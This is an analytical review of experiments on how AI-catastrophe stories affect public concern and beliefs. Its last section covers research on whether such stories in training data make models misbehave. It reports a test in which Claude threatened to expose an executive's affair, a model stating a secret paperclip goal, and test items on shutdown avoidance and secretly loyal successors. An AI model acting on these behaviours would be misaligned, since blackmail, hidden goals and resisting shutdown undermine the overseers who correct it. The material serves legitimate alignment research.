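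These results are better evidence about belief than about worry. The main question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and a person can decide that a catastrophe is possible without worrying about it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that the question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be, so they asked about each separately in later experiments. The texts were also only headlines, with no characters or plot, and took perhaps a minute to read.

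In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date for AI's threat to jobs would alarm people more, in a study of 2,440 American adults described in ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the people given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The study was about job loss rather than human extinction, but it gives some reason to doubt that putting a year in a scenario's title makes readers much more worried.

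### Asking people what would move them

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that talking about extinction is a poor way to get the public to act. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

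Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One message was a very short story in which AI is a good therapist until it makes the speaker doubt what is real. Its low score pulled down the average for its theme.

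A ranking cannot show that the losing messages have no effect, because if four messages each made readers more worried, one would still come last. This result is therefore consistent with the rise that Hoes and Gilardi measured. The method also assumes that people know what would persuade them to sign a petition or write to a politician, and they may not.

Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. People defend themselves against reminders of death, have no experience comparable to an AI takeover, and underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up. The researchers think readers with no feel for such growth find the plot of *AI 2027* unrealistic and dismiss it. They did not test the scenario itself, so this is a guess.

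*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for them because they count it among the films that did mobilize the public. They reply that viewers in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of their own cities. The explanation is reasonable, but they made it to fit a success they already knew about. It also suggests that a given film about AI might have more effect after a serious accident than before one.

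### A vivid scenario for experts

Severin Field tested longer texts on people who work with AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, about a tenth of those he had emailed. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random. The first came from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field picked for its vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The second was an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the third was an older warning about technology in general by the programmer Bill Joy. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired news article about AI that did not mention extinction.

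Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's scenario did no better than the Wired article. They found Russell's passage the most convincing. One expert, asked what was wrong with the reading, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

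Field takes this as a sign that experts hold firm world views that a short text will not shift. He may be right, but his experiment was so small that it was unlikely to show otherwise. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. By the formula above, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.84 standard deviations. Asking the same people twice makes smaller effects somewhat easier to detect, but the experiment could easily have missed one as small as most found in this area of research.

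Instrumental convergence is the idea behind the third step of the paperclip argument, and some 63 per cent of the participants had never heard of it or had heard only the name. A vivid story might teach them more than Field's five-minute reading could.

### Stories with a victim

Another experiment used actual stories about AI, although very short ones. The researchers used ChatGPT to write first drafts about several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each risk had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the size of the problem. The researchers asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were about AI, gave each person one story, and then asked again.

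Concern rose after every story, and significantly more after those with an individual victim. Participants also found these stories more vivid, and in a statistical analysis, vividness accounted for the extra concern. The difference between the victim and statistics versions is stronger evidence than the general rise, because participants were randomly assigned a version. Everyone read about some AI risk, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a story from the effect of answering the same questions twice in one sitting.

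The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others came from news reports. So a story about the future can worry people at least as much as a true one if it is about a person.

Most goal-pursuit stories don't give readers a particular person to care about. *Universal Paperclips* has no human characters, and in *AI 2027* nearly everyone on Earth dies in a few sentences. "Watchbird" does better by showing an old man swatting a fly and a patient on the operating table, as does *Horizon Zero Dawn* with its recordings of people waiting for the swarm. This evidence suggests that a writer who wants readers to worry about eight billion deaths should first show what happens to one person.

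### What fiction does in other subjects

Calvert Jones and Celia Paris used well-known popular fiction, which nobody has done for AI catastrophe in the same way. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with a total of 971 people, most of them students. Some read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a girl ends up leading a revolt against a cruel government, and watched scenes from the film. A comparison group read and watched nothing. Everyone then used a slider from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable") to judge various actions against an unjust government. The averages across the three experiments were:

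| Action against an unjust government | No fiction | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damage to property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The story made people more accepting of violence, though most still thought violence was seldom justified. It did not change opinion on peaceful disobedience. In one experiment, another group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no political theme, and their views did not change significantly. In another, a group read and watched real news about protests in Thailand, and the news had little effect. In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris put the fiction readers seven to eight points ahead of the news readers. But the gap in that experiment between the fiction readers and people who had read nothing was only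 about five points, small enough to be chance.

People who already knew *The Hunger Games* reacted much like people who didn't. If that is true of AI stories too, showing one to people who have already encountered the subject could still be useful. But although Jones and Paris changed what participants would excuse, the participants were no more likely to say they would sign a petition, volunteer or contact their representative.

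The plot may explain this particular change. The heroine of *The Hunger Games* fights back, so readers who want her to win have a reason to approve of fighting. A takeover story in which all resistance fails gives readers no such example, and might leave them more worried but less inclined to act.

### Close to home

A story can also make a distant danger feel personal. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing tool designed to do this. A person answers questions about their life, and an AI writes the opening of a story in which a policy failure disrupts it. The person then continues the story for six or seven minutes, with phrases suggested by the tool. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, which in the story leave the writer waiting 14 months to see a specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyber-attack on satellites.

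Both experiments had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the same subject, and the other used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the personal story's advantage over each alternative, in standard deviations.

| | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the risk is close, against a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
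| Feeling that the risk is close, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, against a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The tool made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed policy views much more on satellites than on science funding, where they hardly moved. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is most likely because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject. If so, stories about AI should have influenced policy views more ten years ago, when few people had an opinion, than they do now.

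Subtracting one row from another gives a rough estimate of the ready-made stories' effects. Compared with unrelated writing, they made the risks feel closer by about 0.44 standard deviations for science funding and 0.52 for satellites. The differences in policy support were close to zero, at −0.06 and 0.13 respectively. These figures are more relevant because almost every work about AI catastrophe is a ready-made story, but each comes from a single text.

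The tool's designers had followed the theory of narrative transportation, but absorption in the story explained little by itself. It seemed to affect attitudes mainly by making writers feel that the issue touched their own lives. The researchers measured that feeling and the attitudes at the same time, so they cannot be sure that one caused the other.

Writers of dated scenarios can also learn from participants' complaints. The 14-month wait helped some people picture the problem but gave others a specific claim to reject. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, where opinions moved more, so disbelief did not cancel the effect. Some people became so interested in their own fictional troubles that they lost sight of the policy.

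A climate experiment supports the same conclusion. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), people read letters written as if from 2050, by either a stranger or their own future child. Both letters increased empathy with the people of 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's.

### The experiments still to do

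As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to play *Universal Paperclips*, read *AI 2027*, or watch *Writing Doom* or the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, and then measured their concern about AI. Two studies from 2026 come fairly close. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* includes questions about losing control of AI before and after people read a set of texts, though it is mainly about wording. The registration for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment that ran in June, describes three video conditions and a measure of support for regulating AI, but most of its questions concern jobs, income and inequality.

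The material in most of these experiments takes a few minutes, compared with half an hour for the *AI 2027* video and six hours for Lantz's game. A longer work has more time to absorb people and answer their objections, so its effect could be larger. Experiments can also test whole books. In a study of *The Hunger Games* and prejudice, researchers randomly assigned 89 Italian high-school students to read the novels over the school year or not, according to PsyPost. But the readers also met to discuss the books, and the discussions may have contributed to any effect.

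Nearly all the measurements were taken right after people read the story, and a worry that fades within minutes will not affect how they vote. Most persuasion fades, but fiction may be different. In 2007 the psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter published evidence that fiction's effects on belief can grow with time, perhaps because people remember a claim but forget that it came from a story. If so, an immediate survey could understate a film's effect. Researchers would need a second survey some weeks later to tell whether worry about AI fades or grows.

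Paid participants also differ from an ordinary audience because they read what the researchers give them, while people who watched the *AI 2027* video to the end chose to do so. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) think that worries about validity have put many scientists off experiments on imagined technologies, and suggest that such work may need unusual, immersive methods. A game that puts the player in the machine's place seems to be one such method.

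The missing experiment would not cost much. Half of 600 participants could watch *Writing Doom*, which runs 27 minutes, while the other half watched something unrelated of the same length, for a total of 16,200 minutes. Paying them the average global wage, about a dollar for every ten minutes, would cost $1,620. Using American participants would cost several times as much, as would finding everyone again a month later, but the total would still be a small fraction of the $160,000 that 80,000 Hours spent on its video.

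## Do they change what people think the danger is?

People can become more worried about AI without changing their minds about what would go wrong. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, but one expects a machine to wake up and turn on its makers, and the other expects a machine to pursue the wrong goal. They could give the same answer when asked how worried they are. But if a company proved that its latest system felt nothing, the first person could relax, while the second would be no closer to knowing whether it was safe.

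Most surveys measure only how worried people are. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of American liberals were concerned about that outcome in 2023 and 61 per cent in 2026, while the figure for conservatives went from 45 to 44. These figures don't show what either group thought would happen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that March. It covers how likely people thought a catastrophe was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved, but apparently not what they thought would cause one.

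Researchers who do ask for people's own words often group the answers too broadly. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans in 2020 to comment on AI. They put comments about technology getting out of control or causing catastrophe under a single heading, "Pandora's box". They call Skynet a classic case, but the paperclip factory would fit there too.

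### "Like the Matrix!"

The most detailed account of what people picture is *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), based on interviews with 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying a scientific or technical subject. Thirty interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Each student imagined a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, whether or not either was likely, and separately said what they really expected.

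Many students thought first of *The Terminator* when asked about a bad future. Others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third of the students named a film and assumed that the interviewer would fill in the rest. One answered the question about a distant bad future with just "Like the Matrix!" Another described everything in flames and people running from robots, and said this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know.

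Only 15 of the students said they liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without being prompted. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight still brought it up.

Two of the students thought science fiction was highly realistic, six thought it was entirely unrealistic, and most of the others thought it exaggerated problems that were partly real. The students tended to think that anything as bad as the films was 100 to 200 years away. A few had come to like AI more because the films seemed so unfair to it. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot, which is roughly what critics did when they called *AI 2027* science fiction.

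The students had much more trouble with good futures. They hoped for better healthcare and fewer dangerous jobs, but many of their details were about robots that wash dishes and houses that obey spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". Their main remedy is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also mention worldbuilding contests like the one the Future of Life Institute ran in 2022.

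Vicsek and Pinter list sentient machines, uprisings and collapsing civilizations as typical of the students' bad futures. This is good evidence that the students take their images from awakening stories. It is weaker evidence about what they think would make a machine dangerous, because a student who says "Like the Matrix!" does not have to explain why the machines would cause a disaster, and the quoted answers rarely give a reason. Vicsek and Pinter also use a broad category, "strong AI narratives", which covers general AI, superintelligence and war between humans and machines, so it would include both Skynet and a paperclip maximizer.

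Some students imagined harm without a machine rebellion. One feared that robots would do everything and people would feel useless, "sitting at home all day like in WALL-E". Her fear is closer to Williamson's "With Folded Hands" than to *The Terminator*, although she did not mention the film's autopilot.

### After they had used it

In the first group of interviews, many students had never used anything they regarded as real AI. Several had tried Siri but didn't think it counted. Science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future. By the second group, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and whether decisions made with AI would be fair. Most no longer believed that machines couldn't do creative work, and some worried that machines were already doing it.

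Some students felt that using the chatbots showed how exaggerated the films were. Others thought that if ChatGPT could already hold a fluent conversation, the films might have had a point.

Students' concerns mostly shifted from rebellious machines to harms closer to their everyday lives. Vicsek and Pinter do not report a similar shift towards concern about machines with the wrong goal. Someone who uses a chatbot for essays sees it make mistakes and classmates misuse it, but has little chance to see how training might give it goals its makers did not choose.

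The two groups consisted of different students, and much besides ChatGPT changed between 2022 and 2024, so the interviews cannot show that using AI caused the shift. The sample of sixty educated young people in one city is also too small and narrow to represent Hungarians or people elsewhere.

### What Americans say could go wrong

Larger surveys suggest that many people picture neither a rebellious machine nor one with the wrong goal. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, in which 57 per cent rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. These people gave their main reason in their own words, and Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* sorts the answers. The last column below multiplies each share by 57 per cent to estimate the share of all adults who gave that reason.

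| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share of those who rated them high | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | about 15% |
| It makes accurate information harder to find | 18% | about 10% |
| People may not be able to control it | 17% | about 10% |
| People will use it for crime or other bad purposes | 11% | about 6% |

Only the third reason could include a machine takeover, and it also covers other things. Pew Research Center illustrated it with an answer from a man in his sixties who worried that society would be too slow to regulate AI, not about anything a machine might want. The question was also about risk in general, so someone who expects AI to make people lazy may have a different idea of how it could kill them.

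Survey questions about survival are more relevant. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, added that they were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others". Similarly, in YouGov's open-ended interviews, misuse was not the most common topic but was the most emotionally charged, and the belief that "bad actors" could turn AI against the public seemed fairly widespread.

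People who think this way see the AI as a tool and a human as the villain, as the television writers in *Writing Doom* do at first. A survey whose only options were a conscious AI that rebels and an AI with the wrong goal would therefore leave out what may be the most common answer.

### Must the machine be conscious?

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked 801 members of the public for the earliest year in which an AI system would be more likely than not to have emotions. About 52 per cent answered "never", and 5 per cent thought this had happened by 2024.

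Other research seems to point the opposite way. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) says people are increasingly ready to see current systems as conscious, and cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most Americans gave large language models at least some possibility of conscious experience. But people can allow for that possibility and still doubt it. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) finds that people usually credit AI with some sentience, but too little to matter morally. In research from 2007, participants rated a social robot's capacity for fear, pain and embarrassment about the same as a dead person's. People also don't change their minds much when an AI tells them it is sentient.

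None of these surveys included a question about whether an AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous. The answer matters a great deal if half the public thinks machines will never have emotions. Anyone who believes this and also thinks only a resentful machine would attack people has no reason to fear a takeover, and awakening stories would make the danger seem impossible to them.

Some people must believe both that humans are likely to lose control of AI and that AI will never have emotions. Android Central reported a 2025 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. If 52 per cent of the same people thought AI would never have emotions, at least 15 per cent would have to hold both beliefs, because the figures add up to 115 per cent, and as many as 52 per cent could. This is only a rough illustration, because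 the two figures come from different surveys.

Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* reports that 40 per cent of American adults think AI is likely to be able to think on its own within two decades, and 35 per cent think it is likely to cause major harm to humans. The second group could fall entirely within the first or entirely outside it, so these figures don't show whether people expect harm because they believe the machine will think for itself. "Think on its own" is also ambiguous, since it can mean something a chess program already does or something only a conscious being can do.

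Some experts suspect that the public is wrong about what would cause an AI catastrophe. When Field asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI will develop a consciousness and try to eliminate people "like many movies". Another said that people expect a rogue AI and overlook slow damage to society, and a third was more concerned about evil corporations than evil AI. These answers were selected from a small survey, and the experts were guessing what other people believe.

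### Describing AI in human terms

Scenario writers often say that a machine "wants" or "decides", and some critics think such words mislead the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou and three colleagues, tests this on 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Between January and May 2026, each answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

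Two sets of articles were about large language models and two were about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. For each subject, one set used human terms and the other avoided them. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. A fifth group, of 97 people, read about the dangers of AI instead.

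Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the results are ten times as probable if the articles had an effect as they would be if the articles had none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that the articles had no effect.

Describing AI in human terms made little difference to people's opinions. The researchers measured 13 opinions, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether people risk losing control of it. When they combined the results for the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 opinions and was inconclusive on the other. For loss of control, the results were about seven times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one.

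This is mildly reassuring for a writer who wants to say that Agent-4 "deceives" a committee. But none of the 13 questions was about whether AI feels anything or why it might do harm, so the wording could have changed readers' idea of the machine without changing their answers on blame and jobs. The articles were also neutral explanations, in which a language model that "thinks" only answers questions. The same verb might affect readers more in a takeover story.

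### A packet about danger

The danger packet did change some opinions. It combined extracts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's account of a simulated test in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The table shows the average change on scales that span four points.

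| | Danger packet | The other four packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The first two results are clear, with Bayes factors of about 147,000 and 37 in favour of a change. In the third, people who had just read about AI seeking power unexpectedly agreed slightly less that humans might lose control. This happened because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The earlier questions included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included the much stronger claim that people may be unable to turn an advanced system off. Agreement fell in all five groups, and the researchers rightly treat the result for the danger packet as inconclusive.

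But it fell least among those who read the danger packet. It fell by an average of about 0.55 points in the other groups, so the danger group ended up roughly 0.4 points higher than it would have with the same fall. Because people were randomly assigned to groups, this comparison is fairer than one between two different sets of questions, though Hou and colleagues do not report a test of it. Much of the gap comes from the people who read about recommendation systems. The difference between the danger group and those who read about language models is only 0.15 to 0.27 points. The language model readers had also seen an article on how poorly anyone understands the models, and one of the later questions was about AI acting in ways that nobody fully understands.

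Before and after reading, the participants also wrote a few sentences about a picture of someone talking to a chatbot. An AI model counted the phrases that described the chatbot in human terms, and people checked a sample of its work. The count rose among readers of the danger packet, which suggests that even factual warnings leave people thinking of the machine as more like a person.

The evidence for the rise is weaker than the main text suggests. Hou and colleagues call a Bayes factor of 2.671 "strong evidence", but in their appendix they class anything between one-third and 3 as inconclusive or weak and reserve "strong" for values above 10. In the next paragraph of the main text, they call a factor of 2.893 weak. No table in the appendix repeats the 2.671 figure, so either the number or the adjective could be the mistake. If the number is right, a reader who had thought a rise as likely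 as not should now put its chance at 2.671 ÷ 3.671, or about 73 per cent. For safety testing, where the factor is 37, the same calculation gives 97 per cent. The pictures before and after were also different, and the second may have been easier to describe in human terms.

Even a real rise would not show that people had started to think of AI as conscious, because the count included any phrase that made AI the one doing something, such as "AI creates content", along with phrases about thinking or feeling. Someone who reads an article about a blackmailing chatbot and then writes that a chatbot "decides" may have learned only that these systems can pursue goals, which is the main lesson of a goal-pursuit story.

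### Does one idea bring the other with it?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that psychologists have found that people judge agency and experience on separate scales. A person can therefore think of a machine as a very good planner with no feelings.

Readers may still add feelings that the writer left out. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen. The viewers described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Readers could likewise see fear in a machine that stops its operators from switching it off.

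*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that leading people to think of an AI as sentient made them see it as more autonomous, and that this effect was larger than the effect of autonomy on how sentient it seemed. Thinking of the AI as sentient did not consistently affect how harmful people expected it to be. The researchers suspect that sentience seems threatening mainly when it makes people assume autonomy as well, and an exploratory analysis of their fourth experiment supports this.

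If they are right, an awakening like Skynet's may frighten viewers only because they infer that the machine will now act for itself, and they fear what it will do. A writer could then leave out the awakening and keep most of the fear, as long as the audience sees the machine acting for itself. This is speculative, because people may react differently to an AI they have been told is sentient than to a two-hour film.

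### An experiment on the cause

A search found no experiments that gave some people an awakening story and others a goal-pursuit story, then asked both groups what they thought the danger was. Audience comments, such as those on *Writing Doom*, can't show whether a story changed people's views, because nobody knows what the commenters believed beforehand.

The test would need three groups, with one reading an awakening story, one a goal-pursuit story and one a story without AI. The two AI stories should describe the same events and differ only in why the machine acts. Suppose an AI system that runs a large port begins turning ships away. A shipment of insulin does not arrive, and a woman the reader has come to know dies. When the engineers try to shut the system down, it locks them out. In the awakening version, it has become conscious and resents working for people. In the goal-pursuit version,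 it feels nothing. Its makers trained it to get goods to people quickly, but it learned the goal of keeping the queue of ships short instead, which it can achieve by turning ships away.

This plot follows Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story because, if the story used a plain order to keep the queue short, readers might learn only to word their instructions more carefully. Before the experiment, other readers should rate the two versions for how absorbing, believable and frightening they are. Otherwise a difference in the results might only mean that one story was better written.

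After reading, everyone would answer the same questions, in this order:

1. How might AI come to cause a disaster? Please answer in your own words.
2. Which cause is most likely: people misusing AI, a conscious machine turning against people, a machine without feelings pursuing the wrong goal, companies or countries racing each other, or something else?
3. Could an AI system that felt nothing cause a disaster without anyone intending it?
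4. An AI system that manages a power grid stops engineers from switching it off. What is the most likely reason?
5. How well can today's AI systems plan and act, and how much can they feel?
6. How worried are you about AI?

The open question comes first so that later questions cannot suggest an answer. Rethink Priorities (2024) used this kind of question, asking 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Whoever sorts the answers should not know which story each participant read.

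The second question has to distinguish the conscious machine from the one with the wrong goal. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models to choose among four causes of catastrophe, and nearly all chose loss of control, or "rogue AI". Skynet and the port system would both count as rogue AI, so that answer does not distinguish between them.

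The fourth question tests whether readers can apply the idea to a new case. Someone who has just read about the port can repeat its explanation without believing it. It is harder to work out without help that a machine might resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task.

Most of the effects on worry in earlier research were modest, so the experiment should be large enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. For an 80 per cent chance of doing so, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs

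n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393 people

or 1,179 in all. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, this is enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. A stricter version, which corrects for making three comparisons between the groups, would need 524 people in each.

The researchers should repeat the questions a month later, without reminding anyone of the story. Ashkinaze and colleagues also recommend following people's attitudes over time. The delay matters here because participants will keep hearing references to *The Terminator*, and the older picture of the danger may return. If a fifth of the participants drop out, the researchers would have to start with 492 in each group, or 1,476 altogether. At the $16.50 that Hou and colleagues paid each person, the first round would cost about $24,000.

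Comparing the two AI stories would be the most informative. If both raised worry by the same amount, but only the goal-pursuit story made people more likely to say that a machine without feelings could cause a disaster, that story would have changed their idea of the danger. If its readers instead said that the power-grid system was afraid to die, they would have added the feelings themselves, like the people who watched the triangles.

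If the stories made no difference, the answers from the third group, who read nothing about AI, would help explain why. If nine in ten of them already said that a machine could cause a disaster without feeling anything, the goal-pursuit story could have changed very few minds, and the students in Budapest may have named *The Terminator* only because it was the quickest way to describe a bad future. If only three in ten said so, the story could have changed many minds but didn't.

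## Can stories about misaligned AI make AI systems behave worse?

Companies train large language models on text from the internet, including film scripts, essays about paperclip maximizers and scenarios like *AI 2027*. A story written to warn people about AI could therefore also teach a model how an AI is expected to behave. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), published under the name TurnTrout. Gwern had already used the idea in his story, in which a machine turns dangerous after reading about a dangerous machine.

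Turner said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. Experiments published in 2026 provide some evidence for the idea.

### From predicting text to playing an AI

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, explain in four steps how a story could affect a model's behaviour.

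1. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, forum posts and other documents.
2. Predicting a story well means predicting what its characters will do, so the model learns to imitate a great many characters, both real and invented.
3. To make a chatbot, a company lays out each conversation as a script with two parts, a user and an "Assistant". The model writes the Assistant's lines.
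4. In a second phase, post-training, the company adjusts the model so that those lines become more helpful and less harmful. The model soon learns that the Assistant is an AI, and it can then draw on whatever it has read about how AIs behave.

A model can learn a behavior from descriptions of it, without any examples. Researchers trained one model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

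Marks and colleagues also got Claude Opus 4 to state the goal of a paperclip maximizer. They wrote the start of its private reasoning, including a line about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal, so the model probably took it from writing about AI takeover. But the text they supplied already implied a secret goal, and the answer Claude then gave the user was harmless. The example shows what Claude expects of a scheming AI, without showing that Claude itself schemes.

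### Training models with and without the stories

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained several language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), at a cost of about $35,000. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

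The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they removed nearly everything about AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. They trained other models on the ordinary text plus new documents in which an AI faces a temptation and either gives in or resists. AI systems wrote nearly 15 million of these documents, in forms including research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. When mixed in throughout, the documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. In a variant, the researchers added a smaller set, about 500 million tokens, at the very end.

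To measure misbehaviour, Tice and colleagues used 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. The bad one usually serves an instrumental goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Claude wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, including the whole of *AI 2027*, and the rest from a textbook. One question based on *AI 2027* puts the model in the position of Agent-4, which is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to Agent-4's own.

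The new documents covered the same situations as the article questions but not the textbook questions, so the textbook questions test whether what a model learned carries over to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives the results after the same post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
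|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 is weak evidence that bad examples do harm. The 74 and 68 per cent in the fourth row are much better evidence. Good examples had the largest lasting effect. They put a model 36 points below the ordinary one before post-training, and about two-thirds of that gap remained afterwards, compared with about a third of the damage from bad examples added late.

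The third row doesn't fit the objection well. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Stories on the web are scattered through pretraining in much the same way, so this result hints that they could even do some good. However, the model trained on almost no text about AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, which suggests the opposite. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

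The test was also easy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a far larger model, chose the bad action less than 1 per cent of the time. And a better score on multiple-choice questions does not guarantee better behaviour elsewhere. Chen (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, reports that removing suspect examples from post-training data usually improved models' multiple-choice answers, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

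### What Anthropic blames on science fiction

Anthropic has used the idea to explain the test in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a post on the company's research blog, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) point out that Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the test Claude could act on its own. They think Claude treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as one would expect if the safety training was tied to the character called Claude.

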